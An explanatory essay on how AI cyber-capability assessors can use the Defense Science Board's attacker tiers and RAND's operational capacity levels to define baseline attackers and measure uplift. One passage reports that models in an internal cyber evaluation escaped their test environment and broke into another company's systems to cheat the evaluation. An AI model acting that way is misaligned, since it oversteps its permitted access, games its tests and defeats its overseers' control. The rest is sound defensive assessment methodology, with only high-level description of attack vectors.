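# Threat Actor Tiers and the Choice of Targets for AI Cyber Assessments

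## What an attacker tier tells an assessor

A threat actor is a person, group or institution that carries out or might carry out a cyberattack. Security analysts sort threat actors into tiers by capability. Hobbyists with borrowed tools sit near the bottom, and intelligence services with large budgets and specialist staffs sit at the top. These tiers were developed to help plan defences. People who assess AI models now also use them to describe whose attacks a model could improve, and from what starting point.

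When a new model has solved most of the hacking tasks in a test run by its developer or a government institute, someone has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. The score is not enough to decide this, because it shows that the model can do certain tasks but not which attackers were unable to do them already.

In a hypothetical case, a model can turn a published software flaw into a working attack program in an hour, for a few dollars. A novice who could not have written that program in a year gains a new ability, but may still not know how to stay unnoticed in a victim's network or turn stolen data into money. A criminal crew already has a member who writes such programs in about a week, so the crew gains volume, producing forty programs in the time one used to take. An intelligence service already has a department for this work and a stock of unused programs. If its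 real difficulty is staying hidden inside a well-guarded ministry for two years, the model only saves it the cost of a few staff.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the effect of AI on the cyber threat "uneven" and made separate forecasts for three classes of attacker: highly capable states; a middle group of other states, commercial suppliers and organised crime; and less-skilled attackers such as hackers-for-hire. In 2025 the NCSC added that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Models have improved a good deal since, and these forecasts may be out of date, but the practice of making a separate forecast for each class of attacker remains sound.

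### Uplift and the baseline actor

Uplift is what an attacker gains from an AI system compared with working without it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two forms. Capability uplift lets an attacker do something previously out of reach, as with the novice. Throughput uplift lets an attacker do more of what was already possible, or do it faster or cheaper, as with the crew. The model's output was identical in both cases, so an assessor can't classify a model's skills as one form or the other without first specifying the attacker.

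Throughput deserves as much concern as sophistication, because forty break-ins may do more damage than one clever one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, leaves open how to weigh small gains for many novices against a gain that lets one actor mount a very large attack.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline actor, an attacker with stated skills and resources whose performance without the AI system under test is the point of comparison. This actor still has a search engine, the usual software tools and whatever colleagues and money the description allows. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that assessors who leave this actor unstated are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". If two laboratories both report that a model halves the time an attack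 takes, but one used undergraduates as its baseline and the other used professional intruders, the matching figures describe different risks.

Zhang draws a comparison with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that the scores of six major agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and that differences in which attributes each agency chose to rate accounted for 38% of the divergence. The analogy is loose, since company ratings have no control group, but the warning also applies to cyber assessments. Two assessors who share a scheme of tiers may still worry about different attackers, though the scheme lets a reader see when they do.

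The comparison matters most near a capability threshold, a level of model capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says developers could instead tie safeguards to the computing power used in training, an estimate of risk, or a specified harmful scenario, but it finds that capability thresholds are the most common for cyber risk. It also finds that developers are converging on two of them. The first is reached when a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when a model can run an attack from start to finish without human help.

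Attacker tiers describe people, so they don't cover an AI model that attacks without anyone directing it. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat. No outside attacker was involved. When a person does direct an autonomous model, that person's tier still affects which target they choose, how much computing they can pay for, and how they use what the model steals.

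### Phases and their costs

An intrusion has phases, and attackers differ in which ones they find hard. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), a Lockheed Martin paper that first appeared in 2011, describes a "kill chain" of seven phases: reconnaissance (choosing and studying a target), weaponization (building the malicious file), delivery (getting it to the target), exploitation (triggering it), installation (gaining a lasting foothold), command and control (opening a channel to direct it) and actions on objectives (the theft or damage itself). The paper calls it a chain because a failure in any phase stops the whole attack. ATT&CK, a knowledge base from the non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. It catalogues attackers' short-term goals ("tactics"), the means of reaching them ("techniques") and documented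 uses of those means in real incidents (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

Neither framework ranks attackers. As Zhang points out, both describe what intruders do but give little idea of who they are or what resources they have. Strom and colleagues themselves advise against identifying a group from its techniques alone, since many groups share them. An assessor who reports how many ATT&CK techniques a model can perform has described the model fairly well but has said hardly anything about who is likely to use it.

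A phase cost profile, which gives the share of an operation's total money or labour that falls on each phase, connects the two. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate the resources needed to repeat thirteen major historical attacks. On average, weaponization took about 36% of the resources, reconnaissance about 19% and installation about 3%. The study counts any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck, though the term more broadly means a phase whose difficulty or cost holds back the whole operation.

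Those percentages apply to one kind of attacker, because the experts had to imagine a median-skilled security specialist at Google working without AI tools. For that specialist, a model that did all of the installation phase for free would cut the cost of an attack by about 3%, and one that did all of weaponization for free would cut it by about 36%. But a novice may never get past installation, and then help with that low-cost phase decides whether there is an attack at all. Cost shares measure what a phase costs someone who can do it, so they are a good guide to throughput uplift. They are a poor guide to capability uplift among unskilled attackers, for which an assessor needs a list of the phases those attackers cannot complete at any price they could pay.

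Some of an attacker's costs are also fixed, meaning that money or labour spent once serves many operations. A marginal cost is what one more operation adds. Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their operations economical. In their example campaign, the attackers use the same zero-day (a vulnerability that the software's vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed) in December and again in March, changing only the packaging and the means of delivery. A model that finds zero-days lowers a fixed cost, while one that writes a convincing email to each new victim lowers a marginal cost. Marginal costs matter most to attackers who want many victims.

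### Tier, task difficulty and severity

An attacker's tier, the difficulty of a test task and the severity of the harm are related, but too loosely for an assessor to infer one from another. The tier describes the attacker, difficulty describes the work, and severity describes how bad the outcome is for the victims. Discussions of test results often confuse the three.

Difficulty is the easiest property to mistake for tier, because test designers often grade tasks by who could solve them. Rodriguez and colleagues sorted fifty challenges into Strawman, Easy, Medium and Hard according to the skill they expected an attacker to need. A practitioner with limited experience can solve an Easy task, while a Hard one is difficult even for experienced practitioners. But a criminal group and an intelligence service differ in money, staff, time and infrastructure as well as skill, and a single challenge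 in an isolated environment requires very little of these other resources.

Capable attackers also use easy methods. Lockheed Martin's incident responders watched well-resourced espionage groups from 2004 to 2010, and Hutchins and colleagues report that those groups most commonly delivered their malicious files through email attachments, websites and USB sticks. Weaker attackers can sometimes buy the results of difficult work that they could not have done themselves.

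The grades are also meant for human solvers. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been overtaken by other models. It solved one of the twelve Hard challenges but failed four of the eight Easy ones, and many of its failures came from simple errors in typing commands. Given its failures on Easy challenges, solving one Hard challenge did not put the model on a level with the people who can solve Hard ones.

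An attacker's tier also does not determine how severe an attack will be. The Frontier Model Forum names both the Morris worm and NotPetya as precedents for catastrophic cyberattacks. A single graduate student released the Morris worm in 1988, while Western governments attribute NotPetya, in 2017, to Russian military intelligence. Conversely, a top-tier intelligence service may spend years and a large budget quietly reading one official's mail. CSIS describes an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, with some rungs already in place and others that AI might add. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that attacker to reach, and CSIS warns that it does not show how bad the outcome would be.

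Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* describes a threat as people with intent, opportunity and capability. Tiers rank only capability. To judge risk, an assessor also needs separate evidence of how many people at a given tier want to do harm and how often they get the chance.

### From the tier to the result

An assessor first selects a scheme for ranking attackers. The two main ones are the six tiers that the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the US Department of Defense, published in 2013, and the five operational capacity levels that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The assessor then estimates what each phase of an attack would require from an attacker at a given level, and which phases that attacker could not complete. These estimates are needed before choosing a tier because they show where the model's particular skills would relieve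 a bottleneck. The assessor then chooses a tier, though there is disagreement about which one to choose and whether one is enough.

The tier then determines the test conditions, including the tools, the time, the computing budget and the skill of any human taking part. It also affects the scoring rule. Zhang asks whether a model should pass a task if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and the answer depends on the attacker's patience and money. Zhang would have assessors describe the attacker in writing before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. This seems worth doing, because an assessor who picks the attacker after seeing the score can nearly always find one for whom the score is reassuring.

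An assessor still has to interpret the result. CSIS asks evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck the model eases, and how the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It also asks them to report what human work and physical limits remain, and whether the same ability would help defenders. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a single evaluation will rarely show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that simulated networks often have no defenders.

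Suppose the assessor in the invented case chooses the criminal crew, gives testers of similar skill two weeks and a modest budget, and lets half of them use the model. If both groups do equally well, that is evidence that the model adds little for crews of that kind, on those tasks, in that time. The same model could still help the novice a great deal, and this test would not have detected it.

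## The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) ranks attackers to help the US military decide which cyber threats it could defend against and which it had to deter. A 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings from officials, practitioners and academics. It concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from an opponent that combined cyber operations with the rest of its military and intelligence power.

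The task force's recommended response depended on the attacker's tier. Good defences, properly run, could stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the military had to close known weaknesses and also prepare for the consequences of attacks that got through. Full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the United States had to deter them with the threat of retaliation. The task force thought deterrence would keep working only because a few states had this level of capability, those states had much to lose, and the United States could expect to identify whoever launched a catastrophic attack. Terrorist groups and lone attackers might not care about retaliation, so defences had to be good enough to stop them.

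The country could not afford to protect every system against the top tiers. The task force instead proposed isolating a small force from the general networks (its example was 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds) to give a president options other than nuclear weapons after a catastrophic cyberattack. Another Defense Science Board group, with one of the same co-chairs, warned in *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) that the threat to critical infrastructure was growing faster than efforts to reduce its vulnerabilities.

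### Definitions and classes

The table below condenses the task force's definitions and the examples it gave.

| Tier | Attacker | Use of vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who depend on others for the malicious code, the means of delivery and the plan | Exploit known ones | Phishing |
| II | More experienced people who can write their own tools | Exploit publicly known ones | Spear-phishing |
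| III | Skilled practitioners who hide deep in a computer's operating system and steal data to sell to other criminals | Discover new ones | None |
| IV | Well-funded professional teams, criminal or state | Discover new ones and write programs to exploit them | The Flame virus |
| V | States that can tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery | Create them | Modified hardware (for Tiers V and VI together) |
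| VI | States that can combine cyber operations with all their military and intelligence capabilities, at scale | Create them | Soviet typewriter implants |

The six tiers form three classes of two. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known vulnerabilities, those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities in otherwise sound products. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in scale, with larger and better-organised teams.

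The task force was not entirely consistent about where the bottom class ends. Its executive summary defines the classes as above, but a later chapter limits the bottom class to people who rely on malicious code written by others, and says the middle class can write tools for publicly known vulnerabilities as well as discover new ones. By that wording, a Tier II attacker seems to belong to the middle class. The executive summary's version is easier to apply, because an assessor only has to ask whether the attacker exploits, discovers or creates vulnerabilities.

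The task force drew the tiers as a pyramid that narrows towards the top because fewer actors reach the higher tiers. It gave each tier a dollar figure for the "nominal investment required to participate". It described Tiers III and IV as better funded than the tiers below them, and associated Tiers V and VI with billions of dollars and years of work. It also noted that ready-made attack toolkits sold for $40 to $4,000 on web forums and the black market. These are product prices, not investment figures for a tier, but they show how little a beginner had to spend.

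An entry cost can be spread over many attacks. Suppose a state spends $2 billion on laboratories, staff and tools, and then runs 1,000 operations with them. Leaving running costs aside, each operation costs $2 million on average. An AI model that saves $1 million per operation halves that average, even though the saving is only 0.05% of the entry cost. An assessor can therefore use the dollar figures to judge roughly who can afford to be in a tier, but not to work out how much a model saves an attacker who is already there.

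### What the examples add

The examples for the two lowest tiers do not fit their definitions well. The task force described phishing as malicious code in an email from an unknown source, and spear-phishing as malicious code in an attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows. These examples differ in how convincing the deception is, but the definitions separate Tier I from Tier II by the ability to write attack tools. A language model that imitates a colleague's emails can reproduce the Tier II example without being able to write such tools. A test built from the examples will therefore measure persuasion instead of the programming ability that the definitions describe.

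Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, is the Tier IV example because software that complex probably needed a well-funded professional team. The task force gave the same rating to the software behind a 2008 compromise of classified US military networks. That intrusion began when someone plugged in an infected flash drive. One operation can combine an entry method that needs little skill with software that few groups could write, and this difference is lost when the whole operation gets a single tier number.

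The top-tier example involved no internet connection. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters with Soviet implants reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Each implant replaced one bar in the typewriter with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Soviet agents installed the implants at customs checkpoints, where they had free access to the machines. American officials expected hidden microphones and were not looking for anything else.

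The United States learned of the operation, which it named GUNMAN, only because an allied intelligence service tipped it off. The Defense Science Board recounts that even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers worked six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification. When they found an anomaly, they argued at first over whether the Soviets had put it there or IBM had added memory circuits. The operation belonged in Tier VI mostly because of physical access, patience and knowledge of the victim's assumptions, none of which a test of hacking skill would measure.

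The task force called GUNMAN a "[then] high-tier exploitation", acknowledging that methods move down the tiers as they become familiar. It observed that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools once others have developed and exposed them, and that criminals were already fitting altered card readers to cash machines. A tier describes what was hard at a certain date, so an assessor who uses the 2013 definitions today has to check that they still separate the same attackers.

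### Three caveats about strong attackers

The task force's three comments on its upper tiers all matter to anyone who infers an attacker's tier from its behaviour.

Strong attackers use the lowest-level method that will work. They keep their best techniques in reserve and hide among ordinary attacks, so a crude intrusion establishes only the intruder's minimum tier. A model limited to Tier I and II methods can therefore still be useful to a Tier VI state, because if simple methods succeed more often, the state can save its rarer tools for targets that need them.

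The Pentagon's red teams, staff who attack its systems as a test, disrupted military exercises with tools that anyone could download. The teams were small and worked for a short time, but the disruption was so bad that the organisers typically had to start again without the intrusion. The task force did not assign these teams a tier, but its definitions place known exploits and ready-made tools in Tiers I and II. The team members were presumably more skilled than Tier I attackers, since the task force called them "a few smart people". Their success showed how weak the defences were, but it is poor evidence of what a novice would have achieved with the same tools.

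When a government uses a criminal group or a company as a proxy, that middle-tier organisation can gain access to higher-tier tools. The task force expected this to be most common in countries that separate the state from commercial life less strictly than the United States does. An assessor who estimates what such a group can do from its own budget and staff will set the baseline too low, and will credit the AI model with abilities that the group already had from its sponsor.

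Finally, the task force considered scale a major difference between Tiers V and VI. Given enough time, Tier VI methods could probably penetrate almost any target, but each such operation is slow, complex and expensive. A Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many of them at once. Throughput uplift could therefore move a state towards Tier VI even if its staff learned nothing new from the model, at least where the state is short of analysts and programmers, but it would not relieve a shortage of well-placed spies.

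### Turning the tiers into test tasks

Because the classes depend on what an attacker does with vulnerabilities, an assessor can base tasks on them and mark the results. At Tier I, the assessor gives the model a ready-made exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) and asks it to break into an unpatched practice machine. At Tier II, the model gets only the public description of a flaw and has to write the exploit itself. At Tier III, it has to find an unreported flaw in a piece of software.

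*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, has a similar progression of tasks, from locating a known vulnerability with the help of a brief description, to finding flaws that existing tools can detect, to finding complex new ones that those tools miss. The Defense Science Board's scheme has no equivalent of the middle step. Finding an unreported flaw counts as a new discovery and so belongs to Tier III, even if a Tier II attacker could find the same flaw with an ordinary scanning tool. A model that finds only flaws that such a tool can detect has not shown Tier III skill.

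Tiers V and VI are much harder to test. An assessor can ask a model to hide a flaw in code and see whether expert reviewers notice it, but this covers only the technical part of the attack. The attacker also needs a way into the manufacturer, the supply chain or the building. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), written for people who plan tests of US military systems, still includes insiders and supply-chain manipulation among the threats expected in a full-scale conflict with another state, along with attacks over networks and radio. A model might help to recruit the insider or plan the approach to a supplier, but a test on an isolated computer would not measure that.

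The scheme also has little to do with what attackers do after entry. The main post-entry skill in the definitions is Tier III attackers' skill with rootkits, programs that hide an intruder by intercepting the operating system's own calls. The class boundaries don't depend on whether an attacker can move from machine to machine, avoid the defenders for months, remove large amounts of data or collect a ransom. A ransomware crew might buy all its exploits but run a disciplined operation once inside. It would rely on other people's code, like Tier I, but be organised and well funded, like Tier IV. RAND's five operational capacity levels take more account of people, time and infrastructure. An assessor who described attackers by several attributes, as Zhang does with six, could record the crew as weak at discovery and strong at organisation.

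This gap is serious for AI assessments because a model may pass every discovery task and then set off an alarm within minutes of entering a live network.

### Cheap discovery and the boundary between Tiers II and III

In 2013, the ability to find new vulnerabilities was a reasonable sign that an attacker had expertise and money. If AI makes finding them much easier and less expensive, a Tier II attacker could have a supply of zero-days without the training or funding that the task force associated with Tier III.

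The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded an early step in that direction. AI had helped find and fix a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Research prototypes could find and exploit flaws that took the fastest human teams minutes, but struggled with more complex scenarios. These findings date from January 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

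Some of the evidence from 2026 concerns the next boundary down, between Tiers I and II. Virginia Tech's *To defend your software, first teach AI to break it* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write demonstrations of how an attacker could exploit a known flaw. Researchers built it for software developers, who may ignore an abstract warning. But writing an attack for a known flaw is the skill that defines Tier II, and the system does it automatically.

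Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that attackers do not need the newest model to work backwards from a software patch to the flaw it repairs and then produce an exploit. The company sells a product for this problem, so it has an interest in making the danger seem urgent, but its reasoning is sound because a patch reveals what the vendor changed. In 2013, the task force believed that good defences could handle Tiers I and II, and those defences include installing patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. If exploits arrive within hours of the patch, even attackers in these tiers become harder to stop, without needing a zero-day.

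CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency response team, reports on fuzzlab, a research system that automates fuzzing, a method of discovering flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A language model filters data, writes test programs and classifies the crashes, while ordinary code decides when to call the model and when to stop. The system has a library of nearly three thousand test programs. CERT Polska finds that a model can now do these repetitive tasks faster than a person, and often better, provided it follows a clear procedure.

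That condition can be read two ways. It suggests that discovery still needs Tier III expertise, since an expert had to design the procedure. But once a good procedure is public, a Tier II attacker can run it without being able to invent it, much as Tier I attackers have always run other people's exploits.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most of the security flaws people find each year are variants of familiar patterns, and that wholly new classes of flaw are rare. A model that mostly reproduces patterns from its training data is therefore well suited to much of the work of finding flaws. This also exposes a weakness in the 2013 boundary, which treats every unreported flaw as a new discovery. Finding another instance of a common programming mistake was always closer to Tier II work than finding a new kind of flaw was.

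Finding flaws is getting cheaper, but it is harder to say how cheap it has become. The full cost of a usable zero-day would include the computing, the searches that found nothing, checking false leads, and turning a crash into a reliable exploit. Defenders can run the same searches, and attackers cannot use the flaws that defenders find and repair first.

The boundary between Tiers II and III therefore still marks a real difference between tasks, but it has become a poor way to classify attackers. Having a zero-day is weaker evidence than it was that an attacker is skilled and well funded, and someone who can find one may now lack the other Tier III skills, such as hiding inside an operating system. The boundary between Tiers IV and V looks more durable, because a state that tampers with hardware needs access to factories and suppliers, which a flaw-finding model does not provide. Open-source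 software may be an exception. The task force listed third-party components among the reasons modern systems are vulnerable, and a volunteer can do Tier V work without a Tier V budget by slipping a flaw into a popular library.

An assessor who measures uplift for a Tier II attacker in 2026 also has to decide whether the baseline should include a public model that can find flaws. If the attacker already has one, the assessor should count only what the new model finds beyond the old one. A test that gives the control group no AI will then overstate what releasing the new model would add.

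## RAND's five operational capacity levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examined how AI developers could prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine what it can do. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. To match security measures to attackers, RAND ranked attackers by five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and defined five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation.

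RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, staff from leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND cautions that not all of them support every conclusion.

### Definitions

Each definition compares an operation with a team with a certain amount of skill, time and money. The figures are rough upper limits. The table below condenses the definitions.

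| Level | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
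| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise and money | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
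| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people from a similar mix of professions, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, and the same state resources |

RAND treats the names of the levels only as examples, and where a name and its definition conflict, the definition takes precedence. For example, a "syndicate" of two people with $5,000 and a few weeks is closer to OC2 than to OC3. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges reducing differences in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure to a single scale, and describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum.

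The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Between OC3 and OC4, labour grows faster than money. If "several months" means four, the ten people at OC3 supply about three years of work, while the OC4 team supplies 100. OC4's $10 million budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would cover little besides salaries. The definitions do not specify whether the budget has to cover staff pay, so an assessor who uses these figures to estimate the cost of an attack has to decide whether to add salaries.

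### Operations and the actors behind them

RAND assigns a level to each operation, whereas the Defense Science Board assigned a tier to each attacker, so one state can appear at several RAND levels in the same year. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the few operations those states care about most. Likewise, a skilled hacker who attacks thousands of strangers at random is running an OC1 operation, and a capable criminal group that makes a half-hearted attempt on a minor target is running an OC2 operation.

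At the upper limits, 100 simultaneous OC4 operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion, the budget of one OC5 operation over several years. Figures that RAND collected suggest a large state could manage this. According to press reports, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

Ranking operations has a practical advantage for AI assessments because a test also simulates one operation. RAND's budgets cover a single operation, unlike the Defense Science Board's entry costs, but they exclude infrastructure the attacker already has. RAND notes that a state's marginal cost for an attack is therefore far below the full cost of developing the ability to carry it out.

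It also makes the phrase "uplift to a state" too vague. A model that drafts convincing emails and sorts stolen documents could help with many routine OC4 operations but add almost nothing to an OC5 operation that depends on a spy inside a supplier.

### The feasibility table

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from password guessing to bribery, wiretaps and military takeover. For each vector at each level, RAND scored the likelihood that a single operation would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These are seven of the 38 rows:

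| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (manipulating staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
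| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The victim in these estimates is an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security, equivalent to SL1. If an attack vector is meant to defeat a particular defence, the company is assumed to have that defence too. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards stealing the weights, even if further steps remain. The score combines whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and the risk.

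RAND says that each score represents the most capable actor in the level. A note under the table instead describes an "arbitrary" actor from the level, which would usually mean a lower score. RAND gave its experts the first definition, so it probably better reflects what they had in mind.

RAND used the scores to assign security measures to security levels. If a vector scored above 1 for OC2 but not for OC1, the measures against it went into SL2. Of the 38 vectors, 10 scored above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The biggest increase is at OC3, though insiders may account for some of it.

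RAND counts eight attack vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table contains nine, but the count presumably covers only those that become feasible at OC4, which excludes military takeover because its score rises from 1 to 2 only at OC5. Most of the nine have little to do with hacking. They include armed break-ins, bypassing physical access controls, placing a spy on the staff and picking up signals that leak from equipment. A model that improves only hacking skill would therefore not give an OC3 group most of the capabilities that distinguish OC4.

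"Infeasible" is a strong word for a chance of up to 20%, because, as RAND points out, repeated attempts raise the total likelihood of success. If ten groups each made one independent attempt with a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 80%. The effect is greatest at the lower levels, where there are many more potential attackers.

The scores summarise expert opinion and are not measurements. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND then chose a "center of mass" of their views instead of an average, and disregarded claims contradicted by evidence from real attacks.

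The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed about digital methods but differed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which the upper levels use more. Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Partly for this reason, RAND thinks its scores may well be too low. An assessor can therefore trust OC2's score for known flaws more than OC5's score for leaked signals.

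The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five methods specific to AI systems. It did not mark zero-day discovery, which AI has since made easier, so the scores of 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals in that row are probably too low now.

### Syndicates and insiders in OC3

OC3 combines two kinds of attacker. One is a group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million and plenty of infrastructure, but no access to the target. The other is an insider, such as a senior researcher, who has much less money and hacking expertise but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment. The defensive measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets.

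Each score in the OC3 column reflects whichever OC3 actor is best at that vector. This is not a drawback for a developer that wants to stop both syndicates and insiders. But read as the profile of a single attacker, the column describes someone with a syndicate's skills and an insider's access, who may not exist.

The grouping could also mislead someone who treats the level as a measure of skill. Insiders are in OC3 because they are hard to defend against, but few could do what an OC2 professional does routinely. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, which is not designed to stop them.

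A syndicate might use an AI model to get into the network, while an insider already has access and might use the model to make up for technical skills that the job never required. An insider's advantage exists only at their own organisation, so a test for insider uplift has to specify where the person works and what they can access. An assessor who chooses OC3 should state which of the two attackers the test covers.

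### The 2026 report on algorithmic insights

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same levels to protecting the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers carry these insights in their heads and can give them away in conversation.

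The definitions of OC1 to OC5 and the nine categories of attack are unchanged, but there are now 44 vectors. Six are new, including approaches to former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the other 38 as inherited, though the two lists do not match exactly. For example, the new list has no separate entries for password cracking or access to zero-days at scale.

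The scoring changed more than the levels did between the 2024 and 2026 reports. In the 2024 table, a score of 4 meant a 60–80% chance of success. For the 2026 report, twenty experts judged whether each attack vector was feasible, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale of 1 to 5, so a high score seems to mean that most of the experts considered the attack feasible. An attack that all twenty considered only just feasible could still get the top score, so it is unsafe to compare scores between the two reports.

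The experts considered several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, poorly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and tampering with the open-source software that AI developers use. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. In 2024, the closest equivalent to the open-source attack was an attack on outside code that the company builds into its own, and it scored only 1 for OC1. The difference could come from the new asset, the new scoring method or the passage of time, but the published material does not separate their effects.

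The panel's disagreements again concerned the strongest attackers. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical defences were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A panel's composition could therefore shift its OC4 and OC5 scores considerably. An assessor who asks experts to score a model's effect on these levels should recruit from both groups and report their answers separately.

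### Levels for defence and levels for uplift

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional. It describes the security a company would probably need to protect something from attackers at a given level, but the company has to decide which attackers to worry about. RAND did not design the levels for measuring uplift, which means finding out which attackers a model would help and by how much, but others have used them for that purpose. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI affects the risk from OC3 ransomware and from OC4 attacks on infrastructure.

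RAND's definitions work well for AI cyber assessments. An assessor can turn OC2 almost directly into test conditions, giving one capable professional several weeks, $10,000 and the use of their own tools. The definitions also depend on resources rather than on which techniques are currently difficult, so they should stay useful longer than the Defense Science Board's tiers. When zero-days become easier to find, the definition of OC2 stays the same and only its score for that vector rises.

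An assessor could express uplift as a rise in this score. Suppose new estimates put OC2's chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day at 30% without the model and 70% with it. OC2's score would rise from 2 to 4, which is the score RAND gave OC3 in 2024. This would be a clear way to report a serious finding, but it wouldn't mean that OC2 had become OC3, because the lone professional at OC2 would still have no colleagues and little infrastructure.

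AI labour makes these levels ambiguous. RAND defines them by operations "comparable to" those of a team of a given size, without mentioning AI tools. If one person with a hundred AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, the operation is OC2 by its staff and budget but may be OC3 by its results. Either reading can work, but an assessor who switches between them could hide the uplift by classing the assisted attacker as OC3 from the start. It is safer to set the baseline by the attacker's resources, including the AI tools they already have, and then report separately the level at which the assisted attacker performs.

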